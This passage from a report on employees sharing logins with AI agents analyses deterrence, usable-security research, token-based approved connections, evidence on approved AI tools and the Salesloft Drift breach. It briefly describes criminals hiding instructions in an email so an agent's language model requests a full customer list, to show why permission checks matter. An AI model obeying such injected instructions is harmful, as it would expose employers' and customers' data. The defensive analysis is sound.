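The decision rule shows how a formal threat can have the same result. If she tells her boss that an agent is using her login, detection is certain, and with the earlier figures the threat of a written warning is worth 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 100, or 18 hours. If she says nothing, it is worth only 0.9 hours. The agent saves her three hours, so the threat stops her from using it openly but not in secret.

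Mizrak and colleagues rank eight possible remedies and put a non-punitive system for disclosing AI use first. It stayed first in 85% of simulations, even when they varied their assumptions widely. But they assigned each remedy's scores themselves, from theory, so the simulations show that the ranking doesn't depend on small changes in those scores, not that the system would work in a company. The survey can't establish whether anxiety causes concealment, because the data also fitted the reverse explanation, that hiding AI use makes workers more anxious about revealing it.

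### How handovers differ from older violations

Giving an agent a login can save a worker much more time than the violations in earlier studies. Suppose the sales manager could save 10 minutes by telling a co-worker her password. If the threat of punishment matters as much to her as losing 0.9 hours (54 minutes), it will stop her. The same threat won't stop her from giving her login to an agent that saves her 180 minutes. Surveys about sharing passwords with colleagues may therefore overstate how well sanctions would stop workers giving agents their logins.

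The larger benefit should weaken persuasion as well. Her guilt now has to outweigh saving three hours instead of 10 minutes, and she has a better excuse because she really can call more customers back on time. Lowry and colleagues found that rewards strongly reduce protection motivation, which is consistent with this. But agents also make mistakes, and if she has to spend two hours checking the records, the benefit shrinks to one hour and punishment and persuasion become somewhat more effective again.

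Many employers urge staff to use AI, whereas they never urged them to leave their computers unlocked. This encouragement weakens sanctions by making punishment less believable. If the sales manager's boss has told the team to try agents, she might lower her estimate of P from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20, which would cut the threat from 54 minutes to less than 14. Her colleagues may also admire her for being first, so she has less to fear from informal sanctions.

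A boss's encouragement should also weaken persuasion when the IT department is telling the worker the opposite, since a supervisor's order was the only excuse that swayed the accounting students in Trinkle and colleagues' study. But the boss's influence can also help the employer, because "Use an agent, but never with your own login" is more convincing from the person who sets the worker's targets than from a stranger in IT. Some bosses would need persuading first, since TechIntelPro reports that senior leaders were more willing to accept the risks of unapproved AI.

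Unclear rules weaken sanctions too, because a penalty won't deter a worker who doesn't realise that clicking "allow" counts as a breach. In Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, Žilvinas Girėnas of the AI company nexos.ai says that employees assume any tool is fine when there is no clear policy and managers ignore what they use. When rules are new, workers also haven't seen anyone punished under them. Punishing someone for breaking a vague rule is likely to seem unfair to colleagues.

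Explanation should work better than usual here, because one clear sentence can correct a misunderstanding. Arguing against excuses should work less well than usual, because a worker who doesn't know she is breaking a rule feels no guilt about it and needs no excuse. Both effects should fade as workers learn the rules, and sanctions should then become more effective.

The last difference is that an agent can go on acting after the worker has made her choice. This could strengthen sanctions. If an agent keeps running and the company has a 1 in 20 chance of noticing it each week, the chance that it notices within 26 weeks is

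1 − 0.95²⁶ = 0.74

But the sales manager may not think that far ahead when she connects it, and each week without trouble will make her feel less likely to be caught.

Persuasion is less effective at preventing harm when one lapse gives an AI agent continuing access. Suppose a worker is tempted to break a rule every week, and a reminder stops her nine times out of ten. If the rule is against leaving her computer unlocked, she will break it two or three times in half a year on average, for a few minutes each time. If the rule is against giving an agent her login, there is a 94% chance that she will break it at least once in those 26 weeks, and the agent may then keep its access for years. A reminder can still persuade her to remove the agent afterwards, and should do so easily if she no longer uses it and isn't afraid to admit that she connected it.

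Canale and Soulis point out that agents also write and schedule scripts, install software and set up other tools, all with the worker's access rights. In their model, shadow IT grows exponentially once these tools multiply faster than the organisation removes them. For example, if a company starts with 10 such tools, each produces a new one every five months on average, and the company removes 10% a month, it has about 31 after a year. If it removes 30% a month, it has about three. These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis stress that their model is not a measurement. Threats and arguments don't affect a script that is already running, so even if the sales manager regrets handing over the login, somebody still has to find what the agent left behind and cut off its access.

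## Does an approved, easy way to connect agents reduce the handing over of logins?

If the sales manager could connect an agent to the CRM with her employer's approval, the company would know where the agent was and could switch it off. Researchers in usable security, who study how people cope with passwords and other protections, would start by giving her that option rather than by threatening her or appealing to her conscience. They argue that people mostly break security rules because the rules stop them from working. No published study appears to have tested this idea with AI agents, and the evidence from chatbots is weaker than the figures people quote suggest.

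### Rules that get in the way of work

Anne Adams and Angela Sasse concluded in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) that security departments had caused much of the carelessness they complained about. They collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire about passwords and interviewed 30 people at two companies. Half of those who answered the questionnaire wrote their passwords down. People had too many passwords to remember, and individual passwords didn't suit those who worked in teams. Security departments told staff little about the real threats, so staff guessed what they were.

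In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Adam Beautement, Sasse and Mike Wonham compared a worker's willingness to follow security rules to a budget. Every rule that takes time or effort uses up some of it, and when it runs out, workers start to skip rules. The sales manager's decision on Friday would depend partly on how many login codes and locked folders she had dealt with since Monday. An employer might reduce handovers by dropping an unrelated rule that does little good, such as a forced password change every month. The idea came from interviews with 17 employees at two large companies, which suggest it but don't show that dropping one rule makes people follow another.

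*So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, takes the argument further by claiming that ignoring security advice can be rational. Following the advice takes everyone effort every day, while attacks harm only a few people each year. Herley calculated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for phishing, their time would cost about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. That ratio doesn't apply to a stolen customer list, which is rarer and far more expensive, but an employer can make a similar calculation. If a ban on agents takes up three hours a week for each of 100 employees, it uses 15,000 working hours in a 50-week year.

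In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews with employees of a multinational company. They found security-conscious staff who thought they couldn't follow the official policy and invented their own, looser protections. The sales manager might do the same by opening a separate browser signed in only to the CRM, letting the agent work there, and signing out afterwards. This still breaks the policy, but it is safer than pasting her password into a chat, and the IT department can learn from it what an approved connection would need to do.

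Kirlappos and colleagues advise employers to learn from such workarounds instead of stamping them out. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems, which describes how an employer that finds one can phase it out, replace it, or keep it and put either the IT department or the business unit in charge.

Much of this research relies on the reasons rule-breakers give. A worker who says "the rule stopped me working" may be describing a real obstacle or making an excuse, known in neutralization theory as the defence of necessity, and an interviewer can't easily tell which. An approved way to connect agents would help to distinguish the two. If the rule really was the obstacle, handovers should fall once the sales manager has another way to finish her records, but if it was an excuse, she may carry on and give a different one.

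The decision rule can express the same argument in numbers. B, her gain from breaking the rule, depends on the best permitted alternative. Without an approved connection, that alternative is three hours of typing, so B is 3 hours. Suppose an approved connection takes her ten minutes longer each Friday than using her own login would. B is then ten minutes, or 0.17 hours. The threat of a written warning, which deters her as much as losing 0.9 hours would, is now enough to stop her, though it is no harsher or more likely than when it failed. The connection could take up to 54 minutes longer each Friday before she had reason to go back to her own login.

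### How an approved connection works

Suppose the employer has checked an agent, registered it with the CRM, and let it read contacts and edit contact notes. The connection uses OAuth, as the "allow" click does, but the employer has chosen the permissions in advance.

1. The sales manager presses "Connect agent" in the CRM's settings. The CRM checks that she is signed in, shows her the two permissions and asks her to agree.
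2. The CRM sends the agent a single-use code through her browser. The agent returns it with proof of its own identity and receives an access token in exchange.
3. The token stands for a short record, which states that this agent may do these two things for this person until four o'clock.
4. The agent presents the token with every request. The CRM lets it edit a contact note but refuses if it tries to export the customer list.
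5. The log names the agent as well as the sales manager.
6. An administrator can cancel the connection on a settings page, and the sales manager's own login keeps working.

The CRM's refusal in the fourth step doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Even if a criminal hides instructions in an email that lead the language model to request the whole customer list, the CRM won't release it. The agent can still do harm within its permissions, such as overwriting every contact note the sales manager can see, so she would want the CRM to keep earlier versions.

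Access tokens also limit how long an agent can use an account. If a worker starts the agent once a week and each token lasts an hour, the agent has access for 52 hours a year, whereas a password that nobody changes works for all 8,760. But many services also issue a refresh token, which lets an agent collect new access tokens without the worker approving access again. An agent that runs overnight usually needs one, and its access can then continue until somebody revokes it. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a token issued just before revocation keeps working there until it expires. That is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived.

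The employer could instead give the agent its own account with its own permissions. The agent's rights then don't grow when the sales manager is promoted, and the log shows which changes the agent made. But somebody has to create the account, decide what it can see and close it when the work ends. A shared agent account can also give people access they shouldn't have. If the agent can read every region's customers, a salesman who is allowed to see only his own region could ask it about the others. The CRM can prevent this by checking the rights of both the agent and the person it is working for.

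Few employers seem to manage agents this carefully. In Okta's survey, only 34% of organisations apply the same security controls to agents as to human staff (Peri, 2026, *The Hidden Risks of the Agentic Enterprise*).

A password vault is useful for older systems that don't offer tokens. The vault stores the sales manager's password, and when the agent reaches the login page, she gets a request to approve the login. Once she approves, the vault fills in the password without showing it to the language model, which keeps it out of the prompt and the chat history. After the login, though, the agent has as much access as it would with a typed password.

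| Method | What the agent can do | Name in the log | How its access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password typed into a chat | Everything the worker can do | The worker's | Someone changes the password and ends open sessions |
| Password filled in by a vault | Everything the worker can do | The worker's | The session ends and the vault stops filling it in |
| Limited token | Only the listed actions | The worker's and the agent's | The token expires or an administrator revokes it |
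| Separate identity | Whatever the employer allows its account | The agent's | An administrator closes the account |

### Making a handover impossible

A passkey leaves a worker with no password to share, so it doesn't rely on her obeying a rule against sharing one. It is a pair of matching digital keys. The CRM stores the public key. The private key stays on her phone or laptop, or in her password manager, and she never sees it, so she can't paste it into a chat. When she signs in, the CRM sends a random number, her device signs it after checking her fingerprint or PIN, and the CRM uses the public key to verify the signature.

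Passkeys stop workers from handing over logins only if the employer also switches off password logins, which many services keep as a fallback. The employer also has to disable passkey sharing, which some password managers allow. A passkey protects only the sign-in, so an agent in the worker's browser can still use the open session, just as it could if she had typed a password.

Administrators can also require their approval for OAuth grants. Clicking "allow" then sends a request instead of creating a grant, so the sales manager can't connect an unapproved agent this way, even if warnings don't worry her. By contrast, she could click through a confirmation prompt like the ones Glassman and colleagues studied. Where the CRM allows it, an administrator can also remove her right to create API keys.

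With all these controls in place, the easiest remaining way to give an agent access is through a browser session that is already signed in. Shorter sessions would limit this, but everyone in the company would have to sign in more often to stop a minority. An approved connection may make using the open session unattractive with less inconvenience to staff.

### Do approved tools replace unapproved ones?

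A widely repeated figure suggests that approved tools almost eliminate the handing over of logins. *Shadow AI explained*, a page by the security monitoring vendor Vectra AI, describes one healthcare system where unauthorised AI use fell by 89% and each clinician saved 32 minutes a day once approved tools were available. Elsewhere, the page presents this single case as a general rule, stating that unauthorised use "drops 89%" when employers provide approved tools. Its closing sections attribute the same reduction to several healthcare organisations.

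Vectra AI credits the figure to Healthcare Brew, a trade news site. But Healthcare Brew's *'Shadow AI' continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) doesn't mention the 89% figure or such a healthcare system. It reports a survey by the publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer, in which 17% of more than 500 healthcare workers admitted using unauthorised AI. Vectra AI may have meant a different article. It doesn't give the health system's name, the number of clinicians, the period or any comparison group, so nobody can check whether the fall happened or whether the approved tools caused it.

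The article does contain a similar but more modest claim. Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Healthcare Brew that unapproved AI was "much less of a problem now" because most organisations had an approved language model and clearer rules. This is her impression of her clients, and she credits the rules as well as the tools.

Usage data from the security company Netskope provide better evidence. According to TechTarget, the use of personal generative AI applications in healthcare fell from 82% to 32% in a year, while the use of tools managed by the organisation rose from 12% to 56%. The rise of 44 percentage points nearly matches the fall of 50, as we would expect if most people had switched from one to the other. But healthcare organisations were also restricting personal applications that year. Without a comparison group that only received approved tools, we can't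 tell how much of the change came from the tools and how much from the restrictions.

One small case suggests that the restrictions matter. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* reports that prompts sent to unapproved tools fell from 446 to 32 within 30 days, and that the number of unapproved platforms in use fell from seven to two. The headline result resembles Vectra AI's, but this organisation had approved Microsoft Copilot before the study began, and staff were using other tools anyway. It then added a browser extension that blocked unapproved sites and directed people to Copilot.

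Aona sells that extension and gives no count of Copilot prompts before and after. Staff may have moved to Copilot, stopped using AI for some tasks, or switched to their phones, which a browser extension on a work computer can't monitor. The numbers are also small, with only 13 "at-risk users" at the start. Still, the case is a useful warning to employers who expect staff to adopt an approved tool just because it exists.

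Larger surveys also show people using both kinds of tool. In the Melbourne and KPMG study that Canale and Soulis quote, 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. The two figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs, but only 22% rely entirely on their employer's tools. These figures show that approved and unapproved use can continue side by side. They don't show how many people rejected a good approved tool, because some employers permit public tools and others offer none of their own.

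All of these sources count applications or prompts rather than shared logins. An approved chatbot that can't open the CRM leaves the sales manager with three hours of typing and the same reason to give another agent her password. To test whether an approved connection to the CRM would reduce password sharing, a company could introduce it to its sales teams in random order over several months and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Every team would eventually get the connection.

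### A model that assumes bans fail

Canale and Soulis cite a model from *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) as evidence that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. The model covers workers' use of personal AI accounts for their jobs and has five levels of governance, from a bare ban at Level 1 to continuous monitoring and enforcement at Level 5. One of its main outputs is a gap, roughly the share of AI risks for which existing safety frameworks can't be enforced when the worker owns the account.

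The gap depends on how many of seven kinds of security control the employer uses, such as software that stops confidential files leaving the company:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use)

At Level 1 the employer uses none of them, so the gap stays at its starting value of 0.77. At Level 3 the employer uses three of the seven, which reduces the gap to 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × 3/7), or 0.47. At Level 5 the employer uses all seven, and the gap falls to 0.08.

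Bello and Hastings conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline, but in their formula prohibition is the baseline, because they define it as a policy with no controls behind it. A company that enforced its ban by blocking AI websites would be using one of the seven controls, so it would no longer fit Level 1. They tried a range of values for their main assumptions, and the gap shrank at each higher level, but they point out that the model's structure guarantees this. They call the model "deterministic and parameterized, not empirical".

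The model also does not show that approved tools work. Level 3 includes an approved route for using AI, but the formula counts only technical controls, so the gap would be 0.47 with or without that route. Bello and Hastings left training and approved tools out of the calculation because they had no sound way to quantify them.

Bello and Hastings instead base their case for approved tools on incidents. In 2023, three Samsung engineers put secret source code and a confidential meeting transcript into ChatGPT within about 20 days, and the company then banned ChatGPT. Bello and Hastings argue that the ban didn't address the engineers' reason for using it, which was to finish their work faster. In 2026, an employee of a community bank uploaded customers' names and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application from a personal device and account. The bank responded by blocking unapproved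 AI sites and tightening access to data. The tighter access is likely to help more in such a case, because a block on the bank's network doesn't affect an employee's personal phone.

### When the approved tool is slow or weak

If the sales manager has to wait weeks for an approved connection, she may paste her password into an agent in the meantime, and the agent may keep that access long after the connection is ready. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026), a commentary on the Swedish study of physicians, similarly argues that doctors adopt generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it, and that hospitals need to decide quickly as well as openly. An employer could shorten the wait by approving common, low-risk connections in advance, such as one that edits contact notes, and reviewing only unusual requests.

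The approved tool also has to be able to do the work. If the approved agent can handle only half of her records, using her own login for the rest still saves the sales manager an hour and a half, more than the 0.9 hours needed to outweigh the threat. Wolters Kluwer (2026) asked care providers who had used unapproved AI for their main reason, and 24% said it worked better than the approved tools. That is probably only about ten people, assuming that 17% of providers had used unapproved AI, as in the whole sample, since providers made up about half of the 500 or so respondents. Another 45% mainly wanted a faster workflow, which an approved tool might or might not have given them.

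An employer could give the approved agent wide permissions so that it never gets stuck, but this carries most of the danger of a shared password. Even a narrow approval can widen over time. Alex Tyrrell, chief technology officer of Wolters Kluwer's health division, told Healthcare Brew that software companies keep adding AI features to workplace platforms, and that these may not have gone through the same checks as the rest of the product. He also said that IT departments usually approve a tool for one particular use, but that employees may take the approval as permission for everything the tool can do.

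Approved connections, like unapproved ones, stay active after people stop needing them. An administrator can revoke a grant in seconds but first has to notice that nobody needs it. This is harder when agents run in many places. Markovic reports that Nudge Security found them on 15 platforms, each with its own settings and permissions to check. The employer could make every grant expire after 90 days unless its owner renews it. One click a quarter is little effort for the sales manager, but someone with 20 connections may start renewing them all without checking whether they are still needed.

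### The Salesloft Drift breach

The 2025 breach at Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, shows that access can do a lot of damage even when customers have granted it properly. Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift needed access to its customers' CRMs to pass on information from these chats, and many customers had given it OAuth tokens for Salesforce.

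The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that an intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Google's threat researchers reported that the attackers used these tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. The attackers searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems.

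The attackers didn't need to trick anyone at the hundreds of companies affected. Strong passwords and second login steps gave no protection, because a system that receives a valid token doesn't require either. A sales manager who followed every rule about her own login could still have lost her customer records through a tool her employer had approved. Companies that approved the tool depended on Salesloft's security, so one theft there exposed many of them at once, whereas a password pasted into a chat usually exposes one person's account.

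Tokens also made the breach easier to end. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens without asking any worker to change a password. Hundreds of passwords scattered through chat histories could not be cancelled all at once like this.

Tighter limits could have reduced the damage before then. Okta reported that the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. A token that could edit contact notes but not export records would also have been much less useful to the attackers.
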